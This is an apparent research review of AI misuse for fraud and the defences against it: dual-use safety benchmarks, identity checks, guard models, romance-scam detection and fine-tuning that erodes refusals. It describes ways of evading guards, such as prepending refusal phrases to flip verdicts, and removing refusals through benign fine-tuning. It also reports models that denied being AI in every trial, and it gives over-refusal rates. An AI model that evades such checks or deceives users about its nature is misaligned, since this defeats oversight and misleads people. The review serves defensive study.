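If the benign prompts in a test concern gardening and the malicious ones concern explosives, a model can do well by reacting to the subject. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) removes that shortcut with 115 sets of requests. Each set presents one task with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious purpose, keeping the subject and level of detail as constant as possible. Each also includes four paraphrases of the dual-use request, making seven prompts per set and 805 in total. GPT-5.4 generated the prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them, and four people reviewed the sets. The researchers then tested 20 models.

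They calculated two safety scores:

Mean safety = (1/3N) Σ ( S_benign + S_dual-use + S_malicious )

Triplet safety = (1/N) Σ ( S_benign × S_dual-use × S_malicious )

The sum runs over all N sets, and each S is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. Suppose a model handles the benign and malicious requests safely in every set but always gives too much help with the dual-use request. Two answers in three are safe, so its mean safety is 0.67, but every product contains a zero, so its triplet safety is 0. A model that is safe on all three requests in two thirds of the sets and unsafe on all three in the others would score 0.67 on both measures. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar mean safety, but GPT-5.4 had higher triplet safety, so its safe answers were more consistent within sets.

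Uppaal and colleagues also measured utility, which rates helpfulness from 0 to 1 and counts unsafe answers as 0. This closely resembles the reward h × s. The best model, GPT-5.4, averaged 0.56, and the average across all models was 0.42. No model can average 1, because none can safely give full help with a malicious request. But average utility was only 0.48 on the dual-use requests, where useful and safe answers should usually exist. When a model answered both the benign and the dual-use request safely, the dual-use answer scored only 0.04 lower in utility than the benign one. Most of the shortfall therefore came from unsafe answers rather than excessive caution.

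High-level answers that stayed on the risky subject were unsafe 58% of the time, compared with 52% for direct answers. An answer can leave out every step and still reveal which weakness to exploit. This is a problem for safe completion, whose middle response mode relies on general guidance. When a model first turned the request into a safer task and then gave concrete help with it, the answer was unsafe only 19% of the time. For the verification email, a model would probably do better to write a draft that sends customers to the bank's app than to describe in general terms what such emails contain. However, reframing may not have caused the improvement, since models may have reframed the requests that were easier to answer safely.

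Small changes in wording also affected safety. Across the five versions of each dual-use request, models answered every version safely in 53% of cases, every version unsafely in 21%, and some safely and others unsafely in 25%. GPT-5.4 gave some of these unsafe answers even though it could recognise the risk. When the researchers showed it requests that it had answered unsafely and asked what sort of response would be appropriate, it often chose a limited answer or a refusal.

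Fraud and deception ranked in the middle of the benchmark's seven harm domains on triplet safety. Models did best on hate and harassment and on physical harm and weapons, and worst on hazardous substances and on privacy. The 115 sets average about 16 per domain, too few to rank the middle domains reliably.

These results may understate the difficulty with fraud. The benchmark's six task types include improving a draft and transforming supplied text, but not writing a new message. A more serious limit is that the malicious requests reveal their purpose. A careful fraudster would send the benign version, and the benchmark would count full help with it as safe and useful.

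On a sample of 120 prompts, the automatic grader also rated answers to dual-use requests 0.71 points less harmful than human annotators did, on a scale from 0 to 3. The gap was only 0.08 points for benign and malicious requests. The worked example assumed this kind of error, in which a grader misses harm because the request's purpose is unclear.

### Asking the user

A model that cannot tell what a text is for can ask the user. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) simulated 5,970 conversations to test how models respond to an explanation. In each one, a user with an innocent purpose began with a request that sounded harmful. Across 14 models, the first answer supplied between 11% and 38% of the information the user legitimately needed. When the user then explained the purpose, the total rose to between 37% and 75%. It rose much less when the user only objected or rephrased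 the request.

The share of conversations containing at least one harmful answer also rose, by 4.3 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 (the smallest increase) and by 55.6 points for Qwen3-Next-80B (the largest). For GPT-5.4 it rose from 4.3% to 22.4%. Part of the increase is because a long conversation offers more chances for a harmful answer than a single reply. Conversations that began with a refusal ended up about as harmful as those that began with partial help.

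All the simulated users were innocent, but a fraudster can offer the same explanations. Asking for an explanation helps only if honest people can give a convincing one more often than fraudsters can. Suppose 1% of users are fraudsters, and 90% of honest users but only 60% of fraudsters give a plausible reason. Fraudsters then make up 0.7% of those who pass, a small improvement. If every fraudster gives a plausible reason, their share rises to 1.1%, because some honest users explain themselves badly or give up.

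### Verifying identity

Users can invent an explanation for a request more easily than they can fake a document. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes sorting sensitive outputs into categories and requiring a suitable credential for each, such as an identity check for moderate risks or a biosafety certificate for dangerous biology. A basic identity check costs less than $2 per user. Wybitul acknowledges that linking real names to requests creates a privacy risk, and that some legitimate researchers live in countries where they cannot get the required certificate.

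AI companies already run such schemes for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes one that relaxes safeguards for verified defenders and offers those in the highest tiers a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Individuals can enter only the lowest tier, and they must provide a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations that want to do offensive testing must provide further evidence of their work. Anthropic generally requires participants to let it retain their data, and it prohibits requests with a stated malicious intent in every tier.

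Verified-access schemes can help honest people whose requests look criminal. IT Brief reports that IRONSCALES, an email security company, plans to use its verified access to Claude for simulated attacks, including phishing exercises. A good exercise may read exactly like real phishing, but a credential can show that the request came from a security company.

Verification works less well for most other requests for messages. Wybitul estimates that checking everyone who asks about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. Emails and letters surely account for a much larger share, so a similar rule for them would burden far more people. Credentials also can't show that a message is true, for example that someone's grandson is really stranded. A developer could limit the burden by asking for credentials only when the model would otherwise refuse. That would reduce false refusals, but it would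 not stop a fraudulent request that the model already treats as routine. A verified user may also be dishonest, or a criminal may have taken over the account.

### Limiting the output whoever asks

A developer can also restrict what the model writes for all users, without knowing their purposes. This works best when fraudsters need something that honest users can do without, such as the link in the bank notice. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) adds that Claude should make clear when it is helping with only part of a task, instead of quietly giving a worse answer. Honest users then know to look elsewhere for what is missing, but so do fraudsters, who can add a link to a finished email in seconds. Filling a gap in a laboratory protocol can take years of training, so leaving something out protects much less against fraud than against misuse of such a protocol.

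For the bank notice, a developer could combine verification with limits on output by giving everyone the draft without a link and reserving the full version for accounts verified as the bank's. The family plea is harder because its whole point is to ask for money. A model could add a line suggesting that the relative call back on a number they already know, but a swindler would delete it, even though an honest traveller would probably leave it in. A developer who wants the model to help the traveller has to accept that it will sometimes help the swindler too, and rely on something outside the conversation to stop him.

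## Filters on what goes in and what comes out

Because a model will sometimes help a scammer, developers can run a separate filter alongside it as a second check on what the scammer receives. They can adjust or replace the filter without retraining the model. But like the model, the filter usually has only the text to judge by.

### From a score to a decision

A filter works from a list of forbidden categories, such as harassment or advice on committing crimes. It reads a text x and calculates a score s_c(x) between 0 and 1 for each category c. The developer chooses a threshold τ_c for each category, and the system flags the text if

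s_c(x) ≥ τ_c for at least one category c

The developer also decides what happens when text is flagged. The system can block the text, send it to a human reviewer or count it against the user's account. OpenAI, which offers developers a free moderation service, advises them to treat its scores as signals rather than block text automatically. When a product displays an answer piece by piece, OpenAI's scores arrive only once the answer is complete, so the user may already have read it.

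As with refusing requests, the right choice depends on what each kind of error costs. If the score p is the true probability that a text is harmful, and passing a harmful text costs λ times as much as flagging a harmless one, the developer should flag the text when

p > 1 / (1 + λ)

Equal costs give a threshold of 50%, and a miss that costs nine times as much as a false alarm gives one of 10%.

However, scores are often not true probabilities. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had six general-purpose language models judge about 1,400 texts from seven safety benchmarks, and all six were overconfident. Hu corrected this by dividing each model's log-odds by a single fitted number, the temperature, which ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. A stated probability of 99% falls to 85% at the lowest temperature and 62% at the highest. The correction greatly reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy, but it cannot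 change the order of the scores. If a friendly scam message scores lower than an angry but honest complaint, no threshold will catch the scam without also flagging the complaint.

### What current filters look for

General moderation services score text against a fixed list of harms. OpenAI's 13 categories cover harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence, but none is for fraud. The closest, "illicit", covers advice or instructions for illicit acts. A request for a guide to running a scam fits that description, but a finished scam message does not, because it gives its reader no advice about crime.

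The service is also weaker in that category than in most others. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) rates the model on a measure that combines precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful texts that the filter flags. A perfect classifier scores 1, and the model scored 0.950 on sexual content, 0.832 on harassment and 0.747 on illicit advice. OpenAI published these figures in June 2026, but the tests date from September 2024.

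Guard models are language models that developers have fine-tuned to judge text instead of holding a conversation. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), Meta built the first Llama Guard on its Llama 2 model and the third on Llama 3.1. WildGuard, which is built on a Mistral model, also judges whether an answer is a refusal. Hu ran several guards on the same English texts, with these results for three of them:

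| Guard model | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% |

ShieldGemma misses so much partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. WildGuard's figures may be inflated because its training data overlapped with one of the benchmarks.

Which guard is best depends on how common harmful texts are. Hu compares them by expected cost per text,

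R = (1 − π) · FA + π · λ · Miss

where π is the share of texts that are harmful, FA is the false-alarm rate, Miss is the miss rate and λ is again the relative cost of a miss. Suppose 1% of texts are harmful. If both errors cost the same, ShieldGemma has the lowest cost of the three, at 0.043, even though it misses half the harm. A filter that never flagged anything would do better still, at 0.010. If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, WildGuard is the cheapest at 0.24, and flagging nothing costs 1.00. A developer who considers a phishing email only slightly worse than an annoyed customer therefore has little reason to install any of these filters against phishing.

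Newer guards have not removed this trade-off. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 and 4 seldom flag harmless prompts but detect harmful ones less well than other guards. *Exstill* (2026) likewise places Llama Guard 4 well behind a much smaller guard on English texts. On one of that paper's false-alarm measures, two Qwen3Guard models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of harmless items. Both papers promote their own guards, so their rankings need some caution.

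Unlike the other guard models, gpt-oss-safeguard lets the developer write the policy into its prompt. A dating site could add a rule about romance-baiting in an afternoon, without collecting training examples. The guard would still need to find some sign of romance-baiting in the text.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on example texts that a language model generates from a written set of rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%.

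*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that is more accurate and uses less computation. The older system checked requests and answers separately, so attackers could disguise an answer to look harmless on its own. The new classifier checks them together, which roughly halved the number of serious weaknesses that paid attackers found per attempt in tests.

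To save computation, the developers then put a classifier that needs less of it in front of the accurate one. The first classifier checks every exchange and passes anything suspicious, about a tenth of the traffic, to the second. If the accurate classifier uses one unit of computation per exchange and the first uses a third of a unit, the average is 0.33 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.43 units. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag there leads to a second check instead of a refusal. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that uses the model's internal activity and adds almost no computation.

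The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a single method that drew answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. These are the best results for any filter described here, but the rules concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A constitution for fraud would be easy to write, but keeping false alarms that low would probably be much harder with a classifier trained on it, because so much honest writing resembles fraud.

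### When a refusal makes harm look safe

Guard models learn from labelled examples and can pick up misleading patterns from them. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined WildGuard's training data in *When Refusal Looks Safe* and found 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled harmless. A guard trained on such data can learn to treat refusal-like wording as a sign of safety, even when harmful content follows.

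To test this, the researchers added short refusal phrases to otherwise unchanged harmful answers and gave them to nine guard models from six families. At least one of three phrases, when placed at the start, changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to harmless for 37.7% of the harmful answers in the main test set, compared with only 0.7% for neutral sentences. The rate for refusal phrases was 6.4% with the larger Llama Guard 3 and 18.1% with the smaller one, and smaller versions were generally more vulnerable. Two guards trained on more varied safe answers, including warnings and offers of other help, were barely more sensitive to refusal phrases than to neutral sentences.

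Feng and colleagues also repaired the guards without full retraining by switching off the internal components most responsible for the shortcut. Across seven guards, the average rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, with little change in ordinary accuracy.

The shortcut matters for fraud because models sometimes write a scam message and attach a disclaimer. A guard with this weakness might classify such an answer as safe, although the user can delete the disclaimer. OpenAI warns that its service can also make the opposite error and flag a genuine refusal because it discusses harmful content.

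### Three filters and a friendly swindler

The most direct test of filters against social engineering is in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), a study of romance-baiting that also includes interviews with insiders and a seven-day experiment with volunteers. The researchers tested Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective, a Google service that scores text for toxicity.

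The researchers could not ethically send real victims' conversations to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-baiting dialogues. Each covered seven days, with 30 to 50 turns a day, and used tactics from a real scammers' playbook, such as flattery, invented hardships, hints of wealth and talk of a shared future. The dialogues ran from first contact through the building of trust and stopped before the fake investment. GPT-4.1 checked that the required tactics were present, and three human experts reviewed a random 40% of the dialogues.

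For comparison, GPT-4.1 also wrote 250 dialogues of each of three other types: tax scams, e-commerce scams and ordinary chats. The tax scams used urgent threats. In the e-commerce scams, the scammer pretended to have overpaid and demanded the difference back. Each filter checked every turn separately, and one flagged turn flagged the whole conversation.

| Type of dialogue | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI moderation | Perspective |
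|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| E-commerce scam | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Llama Guard 3 did well against the two overt kinds of scam, threats over unpaid tax and demands for a refund, because they match its categories for non-violent crime and privacy. OpenAI's service and Perspective mainly detect abusive language, so a politely worded scam does not trigger them.

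None of the three filters detected the scam in any of the 250 dialogues, despite the 18.8% for romance-baiting. Gressel and colleagues read the flagged conversations and found that every flag was for a wrong reason. In one case, OpenAI's service had classified affectionate teasing about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

The dialogues' length helps explain how wrong flags could add up to 18.8%. A seven-day dialogue at 40 turns a day has 280 turns. If each turn independently had a 0.074% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99926²⁸⁰, or about 19%. Any filter that checks messages one at a time and acts on a single flag will therefore flag long friendships more often than short ones, whether or not they are honest.

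The dialogues ended while the scammer still sounded like a sincere admirer, so they contained almost nothing for the filters to detect. The study's interviews indicate that senior scammers take over to extract the money, so the company whose model wrote the friendly messages may never process the incriminating ones.

The results may not carry over to real scams, because GPT-4.1 wrote both sides of every dialogue and real swindlers may be clumsier or more varied. The tax scams were built around typical warning signs, which probably made them easier to catch than real ones. Meta has also released Llama Guard 4 since the test, and Perspective will close on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. A newer guard with a policy on romance-baiting might do better, particularly if applied to whole conversations. In this test, though, the three filters,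 applied to one message at a time with their default settings, gave no protection against the longest and most emotionally involved part of the scam.

### Whether a model admits to being an AI

A romance-baiting chatbot depends on the lie that a human is writing, which its developer could detect without knowing anything about the victim. Gressel and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would tell this lie. They gave each model a human persona, instructed it to maintain that persona, and asked it five questions, 20 times each. A suspicious person might ask the same questions, such as whether the other party was a bot. Some questions added that the deception was unethical or made the questioner uncomfortable.

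None of the three models admitted to being an AI in any of its 100 trials. The true rate for each could still be as high as about 4%, but even that would give victims little reassurance. The result describes models from 2024 and 2025, all of which now have successors.

An output filter could catch a model's false claim to be human more easily than romance-baiting in general, because the false statement appears in the text and the company knows that its own model wrote it. But a novelist may want a character who insists on being human, and a user who has knowingly started a role-play is not deceived. The filter would therefore have to work out whether the person asking already knows the answer. The company may be unable to tell if another business or a criminal has placed its model behind a messaging account. Even a perfect filter would miss swindlers who copy a model's drafts into the chat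 and answer awkward questions themselves.

### A million conversations

Even a filter that could recognise romance-baiting would raise mostly false alarms if scams were rare. Suppose a service handles a million conversations, of which 100 are scams, and the filter catches 90% of the scams but wrongly flags 1% of the honest conversations. It would flag 90 scams and 9,999 honest conversations, so fewer than one in a hundred flags would be correct.

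In general, the share of flags that are right is

πd / ( πd + (1 − π)f )

where π is the share of conversations that are scams, d is the share of scams the detector catches and f is its false-alarm rate. When scams are rare, f matters far more than d. Raising d from 90% to 100% would add only ten correct flags, whereas lowering f changes the picture completely:

| False-alarm rate | Total flags | Share that are right |
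|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,089 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,090 | 8% |
| 0.05% | 590 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 190 | 47% |

If the service blocked every flagged conversation at the 1% rate, it would cut off 111 honest ones for each scam. If human reviewers instead spent five minutes on each flagged conversation, they would need more than nine hours to find each scam.

A second detector can remove many of the false flags. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, about 181 of the 10,089 flagged conversations would remain flagged, and 81 of those flags would be correct. But two detectors that read the same words will often make the same mistakes. For example, both could easily flag a long-distance couple discussing money for a plane ticket.

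A much larger share of flags are correct where scams are common. If a bank calls only customers whose payments already look suspicious, and one in ten of them has been cheated, the same detector's flags are right 91% of the time.

### Judging the whole conversation

A filter that reads a whole conversation can detect patterns that no single message contains, such as affection that grows unusually fast, followed by talk of investments. Gressel and colleagues recommend this approach, and early tests have had mixed results.

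Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PreScam*, used language models to reconstruct 11,573 scam conversations from reports that victims and targets had filed with the Better Business Bureau, a North American consumer organisation. They tested whether a classifier could tell, turn by turn, that the scammer was about to ask for money or information. Their measure is the chance that the classifier scores a turn just before the request higher than an earlier turn, so guessing gets 50%. A small language model trained for the task reached 83.4%. Four general-purpose models without that training reached between 63% and 70%, below the 77.6% of a method that only counted how many turns had passed.

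Methods that recognised danger also did not necessarily give much warning. With the false-alarm rate set at 10%, they first alerted an average of 1.3 to 2 turns before the request, and the best-scoring classifier alerted later than simple turn-counting. All the conversations came from scam reports, so the 10% refers to earlier turns within scams, and the study does not show how often ordinary friendships would trigger an alert.

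Conversation-level detection looks more promising when the possible victim is describing what happened. In *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios*, Ma, Yanai and colleagues (2026) built a classifier for bank staff who call customers about suspicious payments. It makes no prediction during greetings and identity checks, then updates its prediction as the customer explains. On 1,115 real customer-service conversations, it identified the broad type of scam with up to 84.4% accuracy and did much better than GPT-5.4 at identifying the specific scheme. This is an easier setting than a private chat, because the bank has already found a suspicious payment and can ask about it. The accuracy figure also measures how well the classifier identifies the type of scam, not how well it separates scams from honest payments.

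In *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms. They wrote 300 synthetic conversations about renting a home, 240 of them scams and 60 legitimate, and showed them to five general-purpose models a few messages at a time. The models also received public background on each case. At each step, a model could let the conversation continue, or it could intervene by advising the renter to verify something, giving a warning or telling the renter to stop.

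| Model | Scams with an intervention | Legitimate cases with an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 1.7% |

Llama 3.1 intervened more often in honest rentals than in scams, so its warnings were misleading. It also intervened in more of the scams with openly suspicious wording (32.5%) than of those with neutral wording (17.5%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 did far better, and every time it intervened in a scam, it did so before the swindler made the dangerous request. Its result shows that a capable model can spot deception that builds over several messages, at least when it has background facts to compare with the swindler's story.

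The conversations were synthetic, however, and the scammers could not adapt to the warnings. The 1.7% false-alarm rate is also based on a single case out of 60. At that rate, a service with a million conversations and 100 scams would raise nearly 17,000 false alarms while catching about 96 scams. That many false alarms might be tolerable if the alert only suggested checking the landlord's name, but not if it triggered automatic blocking.

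### What it costs to read everything

Message-by-message filters can discard each message after scoring it. A filter that looks for a pattern over weeks must keep the history or a running summary, and in a romance that history may include health problems, family quarrels and sexual messages. *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a small system that records users' messages for this purpose and tells them so in advance. The other person in the chat may not have agreed to be recorded. Sending flagged conversations to human reviewers adds to the intrusion, and with base rates like those above, nearly all the private conversations they read would be honest.

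A filter's usefulness also depends on how much of the conversation its operator can see. An AI company may receive only fragments, because scammers paste in a victim's latest messages to get a draft reply. The messaging service carries the whole exchange, but insiders told Gressel and colleagues that they move promising targets to encrypted apps, whose operators normally cannot read the messages.

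The victim's phone has the complete conversation in readable form. The best-performing trained classifier in Sun and colleagues' test belongs to a family of models small enough to run on a modern phone, so a warning system could work there without sending the messages anywhere. The victim would have to install it or leave it switched on, and might ignore a warning about someone they had come to love. A false alarm would at least be less harmful, since an honest couple would see an unnecessary warning but nobody would read or block their messages.

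## How deep safety training goes, and what further fine-tuning does to it

Filters and warnings sit outside the model, so when another company fine-tunes it or runs its own copy, the trained refusals may be the only safeguard left. In many models, those refusals depend on the first few words of the answer or on a small part of the model's internals.

### Refusal in the first few words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

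π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

Training can make a phishing email less likely by lowering any of these factors. If it lowers the probability of the email's first token from 0.9 to 0.009, the whole email becomes 100 times less likely, even if every later factor stays the same. Researchers call safety training shallow when it changes the probabilities of the first few tokens and leaves the later ones almost unchanged.

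Researchers reported in 2023 that even harmless fine-tuning could weaken refusals. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) traced much of this weakness to safety training that mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. In their tests, a base Llama 2 model with no safety training answered 68.6% of harmful requests harmfully, but only 2% to 16% when its answer began with a stock refusal phrase. Ordinary training does little to instill anything deeper, because people who write example answers rarely start to help and then refuse, and a model that always refuses at once never produces the half-harmful answers that training would penalize.

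*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow. It proposes having the model assess the request before deciding how to respond, which spreads the effect of training over more tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) instead inserts a marker partway through an answer and reads the model's internal activity there. That activity separates harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answer gets longer. This probably helps less with romance-baiting, since a message may look no more suspicious at the end than at the start.

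### Refusal in a few components

Safety training can also be shallow in that refusal depends on a small part of the model. A model processes text in a series of layers, and its activity at each layer is a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in space. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that refusal depends largely on one direction in this space, roughly the line from the model's average activity on harmless requests to its average activity on harmful ones. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) summarises later studies that traced refusal to about 50 components in Llama models, or to as few as 5% of a model's neurons.

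Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether the training method affects how a model computes a refusal. They trained three base models in three ways: on example answers, on example answers preceded by reasons for the safety decision, and on preference pairs. In the table, the first figure is the compliance rate on 2,000 jailbreak prompts and the second is the false refusal rate on 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous.

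| Model | Example answers | Answers with reasons | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.8% / 59.6% | 45.3% / 42.8% | 21.8% / 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.2% / 36.0% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 3.4% / 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.3% / 62.4% | 36.6% / 24.0% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

Training on preference pairs gave the lowest compliance in all three models, but the models trained this way refused about a third of the harmless questions. Training with reasons nearly eliminated false refusals in Gemma but did little against jailbreaks. The comparison is imperfect because the preference method needed a different set of prompts.

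Training with reasons also changed how the models computed refusals. In Llama and Qwen, the internal separation between harmful and harmless requests peaked in the middle layers after training with the other two methods, but rose gradually through the network after training with reasons. In all three models, the refusal directions from the other two methods were more similar to each other than to the one from training with reasons.

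Nguyen and colleagues wanted refusals that do not depend on a few components, safety training that does not reduce general ability, and behaviour that developers can correct with small edits. No method achieved all three. Preference training spread refusal evenly across Gemma's components, but editing a single component then failed to fix the model's false refusals. When the researchers artificially strengthened refusal inside the Llama model trained on example answers, its score on 200 exam questions fell from 35.5% to zero. The same change did little harm to Gemma's score, but the Gemma version trained with reasons scored only 40–44% on the exam, compared with 53–55% for the version trained on plain examples.

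The first and third goals conflict almost by definition, since a behaviour that depends on many components is hard to change by editing a few. Easy correction also has a drawback in an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can make small edits too. The models were all small, so some of these trade-offs may not apply to larger ones.

### Why well-meant fine-tuning weakens refusals

Businesses fine-tune models to answer in a house style or handle a specialist subject. This training minimises the average of −log π(y|x) over the company's own examples, which does not reward the model for keeping its refusals. If every example answers the request immediately, the model becomes more likely to start answering any request. This can weaken a shallow refusal, which depends on the first few tokens of the response.

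*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how little harmless data it takes to weaken safety training. After all the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B were fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, its compliance with harmful requests rose from 6% to 75%. Its score on a general knowledge test also fell, from 69% to 55%, so the training damaged more than its safety behavior. With LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged, compliance was only 2% after 100 examples but reached 45% after 5,000.

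The type of fine-tuning data also matters. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of them. General instructions caused most of the increase, while maths problems and medical exam questions usually had little effect.

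Cao and colleagues also asked whether the weakened models had lost the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal activity and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. Their measure of separation was

d′ = (average score of harmful requests − average score of harmless requests) / standard deviation of the scores

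Every fine-tuned version still distinguished the two kinds of request at the request's last token, keeping at least 97% of the original separation. Just before the first word of the answer, versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38%, compared with 87% for the rest.

This is a correlation, but Guo and colleagues found causal evidence for a similar account. Copying the original model's final-layer activity at the start of the answer into the fine-tuned model restored 97% of its lost preference for refusing. They could also repair the model with few safety examples. Ten brought compliance back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. They checked the repaired models on knowledge tests, which would not detect a rise in false refusals.

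These findings are less reassuring for fraud, because most of the harmful requests in such tests are openly harmful. In one pair of examples from Cao and colleagues, a fine-tuned Llama model still refused a request that mentioned stealing personal information for fraud, but complied with a request for tools that collect email addresses, which both phishers and marketers use.

### Filtering the fine-tuning data

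If some harmless examples do more damage than others, a company could remove the most damaging ones before training. Ordinary filters are poorly suited to this because the examples contain little or nothing forbidden. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scores each example by how far it would push the model towards compliance.

The method first takes 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. It runs both answers through the model and records the average internal activity, h, for each. The difference gives a compliance direction:

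v = average h(harmful answers) − average h(refusals)

DataShield calculates this direction at every layer and picks the layer where the two kinds of answer separate most cleanly. It then scores each fine-tuning example:

score = ( h(y′) − h(y) ) · v

Here y′ is the answer in the training data, y is the answer the original model would have given, and v is scaled to length 1. A high score means the example pulls the model towards compliance. To save time, the method estimates h(y) from the model's activity at the end of the prompt, without generating an answer. The method then drops the 20% of examples with the highest scores, and the company trains on the rest.

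Zhang and colleagues tested this on 10,000 examples each from two public datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. The table shows compliance with one set of harmful requests.

| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | All examples | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 12.8% | 79.0% | 60.0% |
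| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.8% | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Dolly | 9.5% | 78.5% | 51.3% |

Filtering helped every time, but in five of the six cases the model fine-tuned on filtered data still complied at least twice as often as the original. Scoring 10,000 examples took half an hour on one chip. The Dolly results need some caution because Qwen's three unfiltered scores are identical to those the paper gives for Llama 3 under a rival filter, which looks like a copying error.

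The riskiest examples tended to be brainstorming and open-ended questions with long answers, while classification and looking up facts in a supplied text were safer. One high-scoring example in Dolly, a supposedly harmless dataset, explained how to fool a parent into believing a child was ill. A company that wants a model to write marketing emails needs long, open-ended examples, so this filter may remove much of what the company wants the model to learn.

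### Constraining what fine-tuning can change

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, keep all the data and restrict the training instead. Before fine-tuning, their method finds a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that are associated with refusal. It then freezes the original parameters and trains small add-ons that adjust the activity at chosen layers. The training minimises

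L = L_task + λ · average ‖P(h̃ − h)‖²

L_task is the usual loss on the company's examples, h is the activity before an adjustment, and h̃ is the activity after it. P keeps only the part of the adjustment that lies along the refusal directions. If an adjustment moves the activity 3 units along a refusal direction and 4 units at right angles to all of them, the penalty includes 3², or 9, but nothing for the 4 units. The model can therefore learn the new task without incurring this penalty as long as its activity doesn't change along the refusal directions. A larger λ increases the penalty for changes along those directions.

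As a stress test, Asif and Amiri fine-tuned models on ten harmful examples. With standard LoRA, Llama 3.1 8B then complied with 69% to 75% of harmful requests, depending on the benchmark. With RefusalGuard, it complied with 2% or less, but its accuracy on maths problems was considerably lower, at 67% instead of 76%.

Ordinary fine-tuning is more relevant to most businesses, and there RefusalGuard reduced task performance less. After training on medical questions, the same model complied with 33% to 38% of harmful requests under LoRA and 4% to 5% under RefusalGuard. Its medical accuracy was 79.2% under LoRA and 77.5% under RefusalGuard. Results for maths and general instructions were similar.

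The size of the benefit is uncertain, because compliance stayed below 2% when Cao and colleagues also used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on maths and medical questions. The two studies used different training settings and test requests, but the contrast suggests the LoRA training in Asif and Amiri's comparison was unusually damaging.

RefusalGuard can preserve only the refusals a model already has. If the original model would write a polite scam message, the protected version will too. Both defences also work only if whoever fine-tunes the model chooses to use them, and a fraudster has no reason to.

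### What open weights change

A hosted service's filters, account bans and identity checks don't apply to someone who runs an open-weight model privately. The safety training comes with the download, but the user can alter it, deliberately or by accident. If testers find requests the model should refuse but doesn't, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't replace the copies people already have. A company that hosts an open model for customers can still add filters and ban accounts.

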